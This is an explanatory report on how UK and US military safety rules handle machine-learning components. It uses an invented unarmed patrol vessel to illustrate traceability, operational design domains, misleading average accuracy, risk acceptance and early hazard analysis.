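# Safety cases and risk assessment for machine-learning components in safety-related military systems

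## Safety cases, and what changes when a component is learned

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Regulators now use safety cases in almost every highly complex industry, according to ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), a procedure in the UK Ministry of Defence's manual on safety in acquisition. The Ministry expects a safety case for anything it buys that could kill or injure people.

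The methods behind safety cases were developed for machinery and hand-written software, where a designer can say what each part is for. Many newer systems contain a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from a model trained on data. Nobody writes down the rules such a component uses to distinguish a boat from a wave, and much of the usual safety argument depends on written rules.

### An example vessel

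An invented example makes the terms easier to follow. All its figures are illustrative.

A navy wants an unarmed, uncrewed 12-metre vessel to patrol the approaches to a harbour, which ferries, yachts and fishing skiffs also use. A camera on the mast feeds a learned detector, a neural network that marks each part of the image it classifies as a small boat and attaches a confidence score. A planner, which is conventional software, uses these detections, the chart and the vessel's position to steer clear of the boats. A separate safety monitor, which uses only radar and has no learned components, overrides the planner when the vessel is about to pass too close to another craft. The radar detects ferries and steel hulls well but is much less dependable with low wooden or rubber boats among waves, which is why the vessel has a camera.

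### Harm, hazard and tolerable risk

The basic terms come from the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), which practitioners call Defence Standard 00-056. It defines an accident as an event or sequence of events that causes unintended harm, which includes death, injury (including psychological injury) and long-term damage to health. A hazard, which precedes an accident, is a state with the potential for harm. For example, there is a hazard when the example vessel closes on a boat it has not detected, though the boat may still move out of the way. If the two collide and a fisherman is thrown into the water, the collision is an accident.

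Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. The Ministry's definition of a hazard also includes damage to equipment, property and the environment, but its term "risk to life" covers only death and injury. If the vessel runs onto an empty rock and nobody is hurt, the damage is expensive but falls outside risk to life.

The word "unintended" matters more in defence than elsewhere because some military systems are designed to cause harm. When a torpedo sinks the warship its crew aimed at, it has worked as designed, and whether the crew should have fired is a question for commanders and the law of armed conflict. Safety engineering aims to prevent accidents, such as a torpedo exploding in its tube. The distinction is less clear if a weapon system misidentifies a fishing boat as a warship and sinks it. Nobody intended that harm, so it counts as an accident under the plain wording of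 the definition, but it would also raise legal questions. The example vessel is unarmed partly to avoid this complication.

The standard also separates safety from performance, covering operational effectiveness, survivability and reliability only where they result in risk to life. A detector that raised too many false alarms for the vessel to finish a patrol would perform badly but would not necessarily be unsafe.

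Some risk always remains, and UK practice has a rule for how much. The Ministry undertakes to reduce every identified risk to life until it is both tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In applying that rule it follows guidance from the Health and Safety Executive, the national regulator, which distinguishes roughly three situations:

- If a risk is intolerable, the Ministry must reduce it whatever the cost.
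- If a risk is broadly acceptable, and no group or individual bears a relatively high share of it, following current codes, standards and good practice is enough to demonstrate ALARP.
- Between those extremes, good practice has to be in place and the Ministry must also show that any further reduction would cost grossly more than it would gain.

The word "grossly" favours safety, so a second camera that costs slightly more than the benefit an analyst puts on it should normally still go on the mast. Contractors supply evidence for this judgement, but only an accountable person can make it. The standard defines that person as someone with the power to take executive decisions about safety. The person who accepts the remaining risk is its risk owner. In military aviation, the risk owner is an aviation duty holder or an accountable manager for military flying.

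### What goes into the safety case

The standard requires a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe for a given application in a given environment. Because the case is specific to an environment, the argument for the example vessel may no longer hold if the vessel moves to a busier harbour, even if its software is unchanged.

Under ASEMS, a project should start its safety case at the concept stage, when it is setting requirements, and develop it through design, trials and service. The evidence can be historical or analytical, or come from tests or expert judgement. The Ministry of Defence also wants the evidence to be diverse, so that an error in one item does not invalidate the whole argument, and it requires engineering work that can find counter-evidence, meaning evidence that could refute a safety claim.

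Since the full safety case may be enormous, contractors produce a safety case report at each major milestone. The report summarises the argument and evidence, and a reader should in principle be able to trace the complete case from it. It also states the assumptions and limits on safe use. The command summary, which is shorter still, gives those limits to the officer in charge. For example, if nobody has shown that the camera detector works at night, the harbour commander should be able to learn that from the command summary.

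Under ASEMS, a safety case needs evidence for at least nine things. Several concern people and process, such as the competence of staff in key roles. Others concern requirements, including that the project has met its safety requirements or has adequate mitigation where it has not. Each derived safety requirement, meaning one that comes out of design or analysis, must also trace to and from its source, which may be a hazard, legislation or a decision to give a safety task to one part of the system. Engineers know how to produce that evidence for conventional software.

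### How engineers trace conventional software

*Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) is the directive that the Ministry of Defence treats as its principal policy framework for adopting AI safely and responsibly. It sets out the conventional chain, then explains what happens to that chain when a component is learned.

The chain starts with system requirements. High-level software requirements state what the software should do to meet its share of them, and low-level requirements state how it will do so. Programmers write code to the low-level requirements, and testers check the code against them. Engineers keep records so they can trace each link in both directions. The table shows the chain for the example vessel's radar monitor, with the camera detector beside it.

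| Level | Radar monitor (conventional) | Camera detector (learned) |
|---|---|---|
| System requirement | Keep at least 100 metres from other craft | Keep at least 100 metres from other craft |
| High-level requirement | Override the planner if a craft on radar will pass within 100 metres during the next minute | Report every small boat within 500 metres |
| Low-level requirement | Calculate the closest distance by a stated formula and compare it with 100 metres | Requirements on training data, plus a training algorithm |
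| Implementation | A short piece of readable code | Millions of numerical weights |
| Test | Known positions and speeds, with answers worked out by hand | Images that played no part in training |

The monitor's low-level requirement can be quite exact. Let **r** be the position of the other craft relative to the vessel and **v** its relative velocity, and assume that both hold a steady course. The craft is closest at time

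t = −(**r** · **v**) / (**v** · **v**)

and its distance at that moment is the length of **r** + t**v**. Take a craft 500 metres ahead and 60 metres to one side, with the gap ahead closing at 10 metres a second. The formula gives a closest distance of 60 metres after 50 seconds, so the monitor should override the planner. A tester can feed in those numbers and check the result. A reviewer can also see, without running anything, that the formula divides by zero when the relative speed is zero, and can add a requirement for that case.

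A passed test of this kind supports the low-level requirement, which supports the high-level one, and so on up to the hazard. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a plain-language guide from Dstl, the Ministry's research laboratory, explains that low-level behaviour is easy to test and that the chain relates it to the behaviour of the whole system, which is what people care about. Tracing upward from the code also reveals any line that leads back to no requirement. Such a line is either unnecessary or part of a function nobody asked for, and either is worth finding before the vessel sails.

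The Ministry of Defence regards a lost or imprecise trace as serious. Without traceability, engineers cannot tell how the results of low-level work help show that the system meets its requirements. This weakens the hazard log, which is the running record of hazards and their control, and in turn the safety case.

### Where the trace breaks

For a learned component, the chain of traceability holds as far as the high-level requirement. Engineers can require a detector to "report every small boat within 500 metres", but they cannot write out how to recognise a small boat from the brightness of several million pixels in all light and sea conditions. This is why the navy needs a learned detector. The Ministry of Defence therefore places the break at the low-level requirements, where machine learning often loses traceability in both directions.

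The developers have labelled images and a training algorithm in place of those requirements. The algorithm repeatedly runs the network on the images, measures how far its outputs differ from the labels, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. The resulting network may work very well, but engineers cannot trace an individual weight to a requirement such as "detect a skiff that is lying still". When the radar monitor fails a test, a programmer can find and correct the faulty line, whereas developers usually fix a detector that misses skiffs by adding pictures of skiffs and training it again. Retraining may also change how the detector responds to yachts, so the directive requires developers to test existing behaviour as well as new behaviour after an update.

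Code that reads the camera or passes detections to the planner still has ordinary low-level requirements, and the Ministry of Defence expects developers to document and trace them as usual. For learned behaviour, developers must show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the high-level requirement. The high-level requirements must also describe the operating context clearly, including how the training and test data are distributed.

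The training data therefore carry part of the specification. Dstl describes them as something that "partially expresses requirements". *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, goes further and treats the set of training examples as the specification of a learned component. It adds that this specification is always incomplete, since nobody can collect an example of every possible input. Safety then rests on the assumption that the component behaves smoothly between examples, so that if the detector is right about a skiff at 200 metres and at 400, it is also right at 300. The National Academies warn that this kind of interpolation is inherently difficult for some learning algorithms.

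Developers can still write requirements for the data and check them. For the example vessel, one might demand 2,000 images of boats under five metres long, half of them stationary and a fifth facing a low sun. The Ministry of Defence names four properties that the data should have:

- **Relevant:** the data suit the intended behaviour in the intended conditions.
- **Complete:** they come from across the range of possible inputs and take account of real-world distributions.
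- **Balanced:** they suit the model's needs, which may mean including rare classes more often than they occur in life.
- **Accurate:** they reflect the real application, down to the characteristics of the sensor and the placing of labels.

Completeness and balance can conflict. A data set that matches the harbour's traffic exactly may contain too few kayaks for the detector to learn to recognise them, but adding more makes the data set less like the real traffic. The safety case should give the reasons for the mix chosen.

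Good data requirements solve only part of the problem, however. An auditor can confirm that the data set contains 1,000 stationary boats, but this does not establish what the network learned from them. The National Academies describe a system for distinguishing bears from dogs that used snow in the background as evidence for bears. A boat detector could similarly rely on wakes. It would then perform well on moving boats but poorly on a skiff with a dead engine, which is least able to get out of the way.

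Defence Standard 00-056 recognises that developers may be unable to trace a requirement into a learned implementation, but it does not say how to solve the problem. In such cases, the Ministry of Defence requires developers to supply alternative arguments that keep the hazard log valid. These arguments will usually rely heavily on test results, so it matters a great deal which claims test results can support.

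### The design domain, and why an average score is not a safety claim

Any claim about a learned component must state the conditions in which it holds. The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions in which a component is designed, and has been shown, to work acceptably. For the boat detector, it might specify daylight, visibility above two kilometres, waves no higher than one metre, and boats between 3 and 15 metres long. The Ministry of Defence describes the approved ODD as the environment in which the AI has demonstrated acceptable performance, so light rain can be included only once there is evidence that the detector works acceptably in it. A detector bought from a ferry company would come with a civilian ODD, and the navy would have to identify how its own conditions differ, paying particular attention to adversaries.

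An ODD also does not specify everything a system may encounter. The National Academies point out that many applications are "open worlds", where a system meets new kinds of object even while it stays inside its domain. For example, on a clear, calm afternoon that satisfies every weather condition in the ODD, a system may encounter a home-made raft unlike anything in its training data.

Now suppose that the developers report that the detector finds 98.9 per cent of the boats in a large set of test images. It sounds reassuring. Ordinary training lowers the average error over all examples, though, and the National Academies explain that learning methods tend to buy accuracy on common cases at the expense of rare ones. If conditions of type k make up a share pₖ of the images, and the detector misses a fraction mₖ of the boats in them, then

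overall miss rate = p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + …

When p is very small, the overall miss rate can be low even if m is very large. Suppose the test set shows 10,000 boats, of which 100 are low skiffs against a bright sun. The detector misses 60 of the 100 skiffs but only 50 of the 9,900 ordinary boats, so its overall miss rate, which is the developers' good score, is 1.1 per cent.

The score also depends on the mix of boats. If the vessel moves to a fishing harbour where three boats in ten are low skiffs against the sun, the same detector misses about 18 per cent of all boats, even though its weights have not changed. This is one form of distribution shift, a mismatch between the data used in training and the data that arrive in service. The National Academies describe the same problem in medicine, where developers train an imaging system on a university hospital's patients and then deploy it in a hospital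 with a very different mix of patients.

The test itself may also be unreliable. The Ministry of Defence separates test data, which the development team uses to decide when to stop training, from verification data, which a separate team uses to check the finished model. A score on test data therefore depends partly on the developers' own choices, and the directive warns against tuning a design to do well on the data at hand at the expense of performance in service. Dstl also note that badly formed test data can give too little confidence as easily as too much.

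A single accuracy figure is even weaker evidence in military use. The *White paper* (2026) on transferring civilian research to defence warns that operational conditions can differ from those in field tests and so undermine arguments based on testing alone. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) calls for assurance that addresses robustness, distribution shift and monitoring, rather than relying on static test accuracy alone.

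A safety case would need to replace "98.9 per cent" with a claim that, throughout the stated ODD, the detector reports any boat over three metres long early enough for the planner to avoid it, and that its failure rate in each listed condition, including low sun, does not exceed a stated limit. The developers would also need to state how confident they are that the rate stays within that limit. The National Academies find that today's learned components do not yet meet the standards expected in safety-critical work. The statistics behind them give too little weight to rare events, and nobody can guarantee that they will perform equally well in every condition they meet.

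That finding is about components, but a safety case concerns a system. The Ministry of Defence accepts that some systems can tolerate some wrong AI outputs if the overall outcome is acceptable. The average score counts all missed boats equally, but the consequences of a miss differ. If the detector misses a ferry, the radar monitor can still turn the vessel away before anyone is hurt. A wooden skiff has almost no radar echo, so somebody may drown if the detector misses it.

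## What military rules require and who accepts the risk

Before the example vessel sails, someone has to decide whether the navy may operate it, given that it could miss that skiff. Military rules require certain analysis before that decision and specify, with varying precision, who decides.

### The safety clauses of the UK directive

JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI, uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for good practice that a project applies as far as it can. Its safety clauses contain both words.

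The compulsory requirements are fairly conventional. A project must assess safety risks early in the life of the AI and manage every risk it identifies from then on. It must analyse any risks peculiar to the AI and include them in the wider safety case, so the vessel's safety case must cover the risks peculiar to its boat detector. The project must also have enough evidence to manage safety meaningfully. Because AI applications and their data sets can be so large, it may need to collect this evidence from the earliest stages. For example, a team that kept no record of where its boat pictures came from would struggle to reconstruct one at the sea trials.

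A less familiar safety clause recommends that risk analyses include the reasonably predictable behaviour of interacting entities, which are the people, vehicles, systems and adversaries that affect the AI component or are affected by it. It also recommends including excursions, which are periods of operation outside the ODD. In the harbour, the analysis would cover the ferry master who assumes that the vessel will give way, the smuggler who hides behind a larger boat, and the patrol that continues past sunset. A later clause requires projects to assure the AI's behaviour wherever they can reasonably expect excursions, and the security clauses require an analysis of how adversaries might interfere. For everyday behaviour, such as the ferry master's, the safety clause remains a recommendation.

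Under the directive's strictest clause, a project must not adopt AI at all where the "assurance risk", meaning the risk that comes with the assurance process, is too high. The Ministry of Defence attributes this risk to the ways in which AI typically differs from traditional software, including imprecise requirements, weaker traceability, excessive complexity, and behaviour that is hard to predict or that adapts. Suppose, with illustrative figures, that tests put one detector's miss rate for skiffs between 1 and 2 per cent. A second detector has been tested on very few skiffs, so its miss rate is known only to lie between 0.1 and 20 per cent. The second may be the better detector, but it carries more assurance risk. The directive gives no threshold for this risk, so the clause's strictness depends on the people who apply it.

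A project that cannot meet a requirement may also tailor the directive, provided it assesses and manages the additional risk. The cover note describes the directive as in many ways an "aiming point", since many of the supporting tools are still in development. Cockburn and Farrow reviewed its requirements in June 2026 and found eight areas of difficulty, including the management of evidence and human-AI interaction, according to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*. They concluded that the directive is a foundation that still needs methods, guidance and organisational capability. *Supporting Resources*, a page that accompanies a discussion tool made with Dstl, lists a toolkit, not available to the public, for assessing ethical risk under Part 2 of the directive. Version 1.1 of Part 1 dates from November 2024, and the Ministry has undertaken to review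 it at least every two years, so a review is due by November 2026.

### Contractor, acquirer and duty holder

The directive relies on two older standards, Defence Standard 00-056 for the safety of the whole system and Defence Standard 00-055 for its programmable elements, including software. Because 00-055 addresses only one kind of AI, machine learning, the Ministry of Defence warns that a project using another kind may have to work out further considerations.

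Under these standards, the contractor that builds the example vessel would analyse the hazards, train and test the detector, and hand over the safety case report. The acquirer, the Ministry's project team, would set the requirements and write the contract. The operator would run the vessel within the limits in the command summary, and a risk owner would accept the remaining risk.

Under JSP 936, a project team acquiring a model for a safety-related application must require the supplier to provide evidence for the safety argument and show that it has suitable people, processes and experience. Most developers build on commercial or open-source libraries, and a supplier who does so must argue convincingly that the libraries have not undermined confidence in the result. If the evidence still falls short, the team may have to set up its own assurance capabilities, which needs specialist judgement.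 *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a brief from the US think tank CSIS, recommends equipping the Ministry to be an "intelligent customer" of AI and growing a market of trusted suppliers and assurers.

In 2026 the Defence AI Centre, which gives technical direction on AI within the Ministry, published an AI Practitioner's Handbook. *AI and Defence*, a law firm's summary by Whittaker, describes the handbook's templates for model cards, which record a model's purpose, performance, risks and limitations. System cards record the risks and environment of the system around the model. The handbook also maps the activities, evidence and escalation routes that connect development teams to senior officials. The system card is probably more useful for a safety case, because the detector's miss rate means little without information about what the radar can detect.

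In the operating commands, the risk owner is a senior, operating or delivery duty holder. These levels run from the head of the organisation down to those closest to the activity. JSP 936 requires risk owners to judge throughout the AI's life whether the evidence is adequate. When the operating environment is changing fast, they must understand the uncertainty and explain the risk to everyone involved. Before anyone reuses or retrains an existing model, the risk owner must also have seen enough about its known errors, assumptions and ODD to understand the risk. A duty holder's acceptance of the boat detector in March therefore does not cover the version that the contractor retrained in June.

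The Ministry of Defence also wants named people other than the duty holder to be responsible for contributing factors, such as the correctness of the training data.

Ethical risk has a separate chain of approval. Each major organisation within the Ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who ensures that its AI projects have appropriate ethical assurance. Each use of AI receives an ethical risk rating, which takes account of the controls in place. The organisation can oversee minor and moderate risks itself, but major risks go to a defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments. Severe and critical risks go to the Second Permanent Under Secretary, one of the Ministry's most senior officials, or in exceptional cases to ministers.

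The ethical and safety decisions may need to be made at different levels. The vessel might pose little risk to life but still be contentious enough to need ethical approval from far above the duty holder. That approval would not settle whether the risk to fishermen was ALARP, since existing responsibilities for software do not change simply because the software includes AI.

### What the military aviation regulator advises

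The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, gives more specific advice on design in its notice *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025). The notice has the status of guidance. It covers safety-related systems that influence an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety features, and includes advice on air traffic equipment.

The regulator does not believe that anyone can yet prescribe a solution to the problems of low-level requirements and their verification without help from the system's architecture. It therefore recommends that early applications use the most appropriate training methods, such as supervised learning (in which every training example carries the correct answer), with large, high-quality data sets. Developers should then freeze the model and use it only within a defined ODD. Designers should also reduce the learned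 component's criticality, or how much depends on its being right, for example by adding a conventionally built safety monitor that bounds the behaviour of the whole system.

The example vessel has a fixed network and a radar monitor, as the regulator would advise, although aviation guidance does not apply to boats. The monitor reduces the detector's criticality far more for detecting ferries than for detecting wooden skiffs.

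Adaptive systems, which adjust their behaviour in service, are harder to assure. The Military Aviation Authority expects that using one for a safety-related function in an uncertified drone would leave an assurance deficit, meaning that the evidence would give less confidence than the safety argument needs. The drone might then need a manual override, a "kill switch" or restrictions on its use.

Under the notice, developers should also agree their approach with the regulator early. An applicant with a certified aircraft should raise a formal review item and obtain the regulator's agreement, and there is an equivalent process for air traffic equipment. Developers of uncertified drones should talk to the regulator early, and the scrutiny they face depends partly on the risk to life for people other than the operators. Early agreement matters because, in the regulator's view, testing at the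 end cannot replace development assurance, and testing a learned component in every foreseeable condition is infeasible. Whatever the tests find, developers should acknowledge that the component may behave anomalously and mitigate the consequences.

Some of this was new. The Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Safety Critical Systems* (2024), issued 20 months earlier, was shorter and differed on several points.

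| | February 2024 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Safety-critical systems with a direct influence on flight path, propulsion or safety features | Safety-related systems with an influence on any of these |
| View of the technology | Inherently non-deterministic | Conceptually the same as any other development approach |
| Design advice | Show reliability and robustness, including fail-safe modes | Freeze the model, reduce its criticality, consider safety monitors |
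| Standards | Specific aviation standards to follow | Civil, industry and academic guidance to consider |

A network with fixed weights normally gives the same output whenever it receives the same image, so "non-deterministic" is not a very good description. The difficulty is that nobody can be sure what it will do with a new image.

The change on standards has more practical effect, because developers now have to propose an approach and defend it. In 2024 the Military Aviation Authority told developers to apply its existing principles until bespoke AI standards arrived. The later notice keeps the principles, including ALARP, but no longer promises bespoke standards and offers additional guidance "as needed".

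### Acceptance by level in the United States

The US Department of Defense manages system safety under the standard MIL-STD-882E. Analysts rate the severity and probability of a possible mishap (the US term for an accident), and the two ratings together give a risk level. The level of the residual risk determines who can accept it. A programme manager can accept a low risk, while a high one goes to a senior acquisition official. The standard also grades software by its control over hazards, which affects how rigorously developers have to work on it.

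Braun, Brettin and colleagues (2026) compare defence and automotive safety in *Managing Inherent Risk*. Working from revision E, as amended in 2023, they summarise the US rule as acceptance of risk by the procuring authority. This differs from the British duty holder system partly in where the person accepting the risk works. Somebody in the procurement chain may accept a risk for every harbour where the vessel might serve, whereas a duty holder in an operating command is better placed to notice that the fishing season has just begun in a particular harbour. US practice, however, makes it much clearer how senior the person accepting a given risk has to be.

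AI-specific detail tends to be in other documents. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* follows an imagined AI targeting programme through the Pentagon's rules for buying software. The core testing guidance did not fully cover what the programme needed, so the rest had to come from supplementary guidance by the Chief Digital and AI Office.

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written by staff from that office and two research organisations, proposes a process that starts with a single top-level claim. The claim is that, within its defined scope, the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk throughout its life. Developers divide this into smaller claims and decide what evidence each will need and who will review it. They then assess the system, fix any problems they find and reassess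 it until the stakeholders accept the case. After the system is fielded, they monitor it and reassess it at regular intervals and after major changes. The declaration of assurance no longer holds if the monitoring stops.

The main benefit is that specialists have to look at each other's work. Kapusta and colleagues describe a security team that tests a robot's software for familiar weaknesses and a safety board that checks its mechanical parts. Both are satisfied, but neither has considered that a specially designed patch in front of the camera could make the robot move dangerously. For the example vessel, specialists might similarly fail to consider that a painted panel could make the detector overlook a boat.

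However, the framework prescribes neither specific roles nor acceptable levels of risk, so each organisation must make the hardest decision itself: what "unacceptable" means and who may say so. The top-level claim also combines effectiveness with safety, which Defence Standard 00-056 keeps separate, so reviewers would have to check that success on patrol did not make up for a weak safety argument about skiffs. Finally, the claim holds only within the defined scope. Kapusta and colleagues ask developers to include foreseeable misuse in that scope, but the claim would not cover a foreseeable excursion that nobody wrote down.

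### Civil methods and allied work in Europe

The legislation that the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, applies to civil aircraft does not cover military aircraft, and each nation regulates the airworthiness of its own. The European Defence Agency has set up a forum where national authorities harmonise their requirements, and has produced common certification criteria that refer to existing civil and military standards. *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products* (2025), by the Airbus engineers de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart, examines whether the methods that civil aviation is developing for learned components would work for military ones.

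Those methods are called learning assurance. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, going down from requirements to design and back up through testing. Learning assurance turns this into a W. In the first V, engineers set requirements for the model and its data, then train and verify the model. In the second, they implement the trained model on its real hardware and verify it again.

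In a hypothetical aerial refuelling example, a network finds the receiving aircraft in pictures from the tanker's cameras. The system requirements limit it to F-15s and F-16s, in clear or cloudy skies, over sea or desert. The engineers refine the sky requirement into four lighting conditions (sunny or cloudy, morning or afternoon), each of which must make up a quarter of the main data sets. They also specify that 30 per cent of the pictures should show only F-15s, 30 per cent only F-16s, 30 per cent both and 10 per cent no receiver. Real pictures cannot cover the whole ODD, so simulated ones have to fill the gaps.

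This restores part of the trace that machine learning breaks, because a reviewer can follow a weather condition from the system requirement to the training data. The trace is still incomplete, because a set of 1,000 pictures could meet both rules on proportions even if all 250 of its cloudy-morning pictures showed only F-15s. The network's training pictures would then include no F-16 on a cloudy morning.

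The refuelling example also has low criticality. A safety assessment gave the network development assurance level D, on a scale where A is for catastrophic failures, and a requirement limits the safety effects of its failure to minor ones. Keeping criticality low is sensible, and the British regulator also recommends it, but the example shows little about how the civil process would handle a detector whose mistakes could cause someone to drown.

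de Cacqueray and colleagues think that civil specifications may not be enough in any case, and that future military standards may have to deal with mission criticality, robustness in combat and ethics. The main civil process standard was still forthcoming when they wrote, and will at first cover only supervised learning that takes place before deployment. A working group led by the European Defence Agency has published a white paper to prepare the ground for defence standards.

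NATO's revised AI strategy of 2024 reaffirms six principles: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. These principles don't specify how many skiffs a detector may miss, so allies who accept all six can still disagree about that number. NATO has more detailed guidance on risk assessment methods for munitions, a category that doesn't include boat detectors.

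### Weighing an averted threat against a risk to bystanders

All these rules deal with harm that a system might cause, but a navy buys a patrol vessel to prevent harm. Braun and colleagues want designers and decision-makers to weigh the two explicitly. They use the example of a ground-based air defence system, which fires missiles at airborne targets and often has to stand among the civilian buildings it protects. It involves three categories of risk:

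- Unintended harm that the system causes, such as debris from a successful interception falling on a house, or a missile launching without a command.
- Intended harm to something that poses a threat, such as the destruction of an incoming missile.
- Harm that an external threat will do if nobody stops it.

Engineers should manage unintended harm much as they would in a civil system, while intended harm, as with the torpedo, is a matter for commanders and the law of armed conflict. In the earlier example, a weapon system mistakes a fishing boat for a warship. The boat posed no threat, so on this wording its loss is unintended harm, which falls to safety engineers.

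External threats are the reason for accepting the other risks. Without a threat, there is little to justify putting missiles beside a housing estate. Braun and colleagues argue that if the system reduces a serious threat enough, the overall balance may justify deployment or even require it.

The example vessel is unarmed, but its patrols might prevent an attack on the harbour's ferry terminal. Let c be the number of deaths a year that the vessel is expected to cause, q the chance of an attack in a given year, e the fraction of attacks that patrols would prevent, and L the number of deaths in an attack. Deploying the vessel then changes the expected number of deaths a year by

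c − q × e × L

Suppose, for illustration, that c is 0.002, e is one half and L is 20. If the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 a year, the patrols prevent 0.01 deaths a year, five times as many as they cause. If it is 1 in 5,000, they prevent as many deaths as they cause, and if it is 1 in 10,000, they prevent 0.001 a year, half as many as they cause.

Nobody can estimate the chance of an attack that precisely. Braun and colleagues accept that such risks are extremely hard to calculate because they depend on what other people will decide. They also note that a deployed system can itself become a target and affect escalation. An independent reviewer may also not be allowed to see the intelligence behind q, although they can test how often the detector misses skiffs.

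Even a reliable total would not settle who should bear the risk. The people most likely to die in a collision are fishermen, while most of the people the patrols protect are ferry passengers. Koopman and Widen's work on automated cars raises a related worry called "risk subsidy", where a system reduces risk overall but still behaves unacceptably in particular conditions. Braun and colleagues discuss this worry and argue that their balance avoids an unfair subsidy because it compares the benefit and the collateral damage within a single scenario.

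That reply is strongest for debris from an interception, where the same event causes the damage and provides the protection, though the debris may fall on people the incoming missile would never have reached. It is much weaker for the vessel, which is most likely to hit a skiff when nobody is attacking the harbour, and for an air defence missile that goes off by accident in peacetime.

ALARP also prevents the navy from using an averted threat to justify a danger to fishermen that it could easily remove. Suppose that running more slowly near fishing boats would cut the vessel's expected deaths from 0.002 a year to 0.0005, while barely affecting the patrols. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of attack, the balance favours deployment at either speed, but ALARP would still require the navy to slow down. The threat can help to justify patrolling at all. It may also affect how much remaining risk people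 will tolerate, which Braun and colleagues expect to differ greatly between peace and war.

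## Hazard analysis early in the lifecycle

Engineers can make the vessel slow down near fishing boats at any point in its life by changing a setting in the planner, but many other safety measures are easy to add only at the start. For example, if all the training pictures were taken in summer and sea trials in March show that the detector misses skiffs against a low winter sun, the project may have to wait until November to get the pictures it lacks.

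A hazard analysis before data collection could have revealed the need. In argument templates that the consultancy Adelard produced for Dstl, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) explain that UK defence guidance already calls for a preliminary analysis to inform the first system requirements, and for further analyses throughout the system's life. When a system includes a machine-learning component, the preliminary analysis also has to settle what data to gather, what the component may control, and whether to use machine learning at all.

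### Decisions that come before the data

Choosing data includes choosing what to record about it. Green (2023), in *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*, a talk on US practice, recommends early work with the data set during preliminary hazard analysis. Later analyses of requirements and functions justify buying data and metadata, which are facts about the data such as the height of the sun in each picture. If nobody records the sun's height, developers cannot easily calculate the miss rate in low sun later, even if they have many low-sun pictures.

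The team also decides how much authority to give the detector. The team might allow a detection to slow the vessel or turn it away from a boat, but never to cancel a turn that the radar monitor has commanded.

A project can easily skip asking whether it needs machine learning. *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy and Sivapragasam, 2021) proposes a simple score for US Navy projects. A function gets one point if developers build it from approximations, such as simulated data, instead of an equation that accurately represents the physics. It gets another if they build it from samples that cover only part of what it will encounter in use. Any function with at least one point needs special analysis. The monitor's formula for closest distance scores zero. The boat detector scores one because it is built from sample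 photographs, and would score two if the developers added synthetic pictures.

The team must then explain why conventional code cannot do all or part of the job. Ferries show up well on radar, so conventional tracking could handle them and leave only small craft to the detector. If the team wants to use a deep network, it must also say whether it has enough data for one and whether it considered older, simpler algorithms. Nagy and Sivapragasam prefer conventional code where it can meet the need.

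### The steps

The methods differ in vocabulary but follow much the same course. For the example vessel, it runs as follows:

1. **State the function and its context.** The detector reports small boats within 500 metres to the planner, in daylight, in a harbour with ferries, yachts and skiffs.
2. **List the accidents and the hazards that precede them.** One accident is a collision with an occupied boat. It could follow from closing on a boat that the detector has missed, or from swerving to avoid a boat that does not exist.
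3. **Ask how the function could go wrong.** A report could be absent, wrong (the skiff is in a different place), late (the skiff is already 100 metres away) or misleading (a wave gets a high confidence score).
4. **Trace the causes** into the data, the labels, the training and the deployment.
5. **Rate the risk** of each hazard.
6. **Return new hazards to system level.** If a chosen design creates a hazard, the team writes a derived safety requirement to deal with it, then analyses that requirement too.

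For the third step, the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a British professional body, offers a longer list of prompts in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024). They include "as well as", "part of" and "opposite". "As well as" might lead someone to ask what happens if the detector reports a skiff and its reflection as two boats, and "part of" to ask what happens if it reports two skiffs tied together as one. The IET also lists failures more specific to AI, including distribution shift and model uncertainty, and suggests that a data scientist join the team, since safety engineers may not know how models fail.

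The fourth step can grow very quickly. Nagy and Miller (2021), in *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety*, list 31 root causes of failure in AI systems. Some lie in the training data, such as wrong labels and missing rare cases. Others involve data validation, the algorithm, the data that arrive in service, operators or adversaries. In one example, somebody labels a landmark as 1,500 feet high when it is 1,500 metres high, and a weapon that navigates by it flies into the ground. At least 15 weapon functions might use machine learning, so Nagy and Miller count at least 465 combinations of one cause and one function to assess. Allowing for two causes at once would add 465 pairs of causes for each function, or nearly 7,000 more combinations. A team has to choose which to study closely, and the severity of the resulting accident is the obvious guide.

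Rating the risk is difficult before the model exists. Risk criteria often state likelihood as failures per year or per operating hour, whereas developers measure a detector in misses per hundred boats. Bloomfield and colleagues note that someone must convert one into the other and decide which misses are dangerous. When nobody can quantify the likelihood of failure, they suggest assuming the worst case. For the example vessel, this means first assuming that the detector misses every skiff. If the design is still tolerable, safety hardly depends on the detector. Otherwise, the shortfall shows how much the detector must contribute, which is the starting point for any numerical target.

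The rating should also cover the extra demands that the learned component places on other defences. The IET warns that an AI system may increase how often a safety function has to act, and so how often it can fail. Suppose the radar monitor fails on one demand in 1,000. If false detections make the planner swerve towards other craft, and demands on the monitor rise from 10 a year to 100, its expected failures rise from 0.01 a year to 0.1, even though its failure rate per demand is unchanged.

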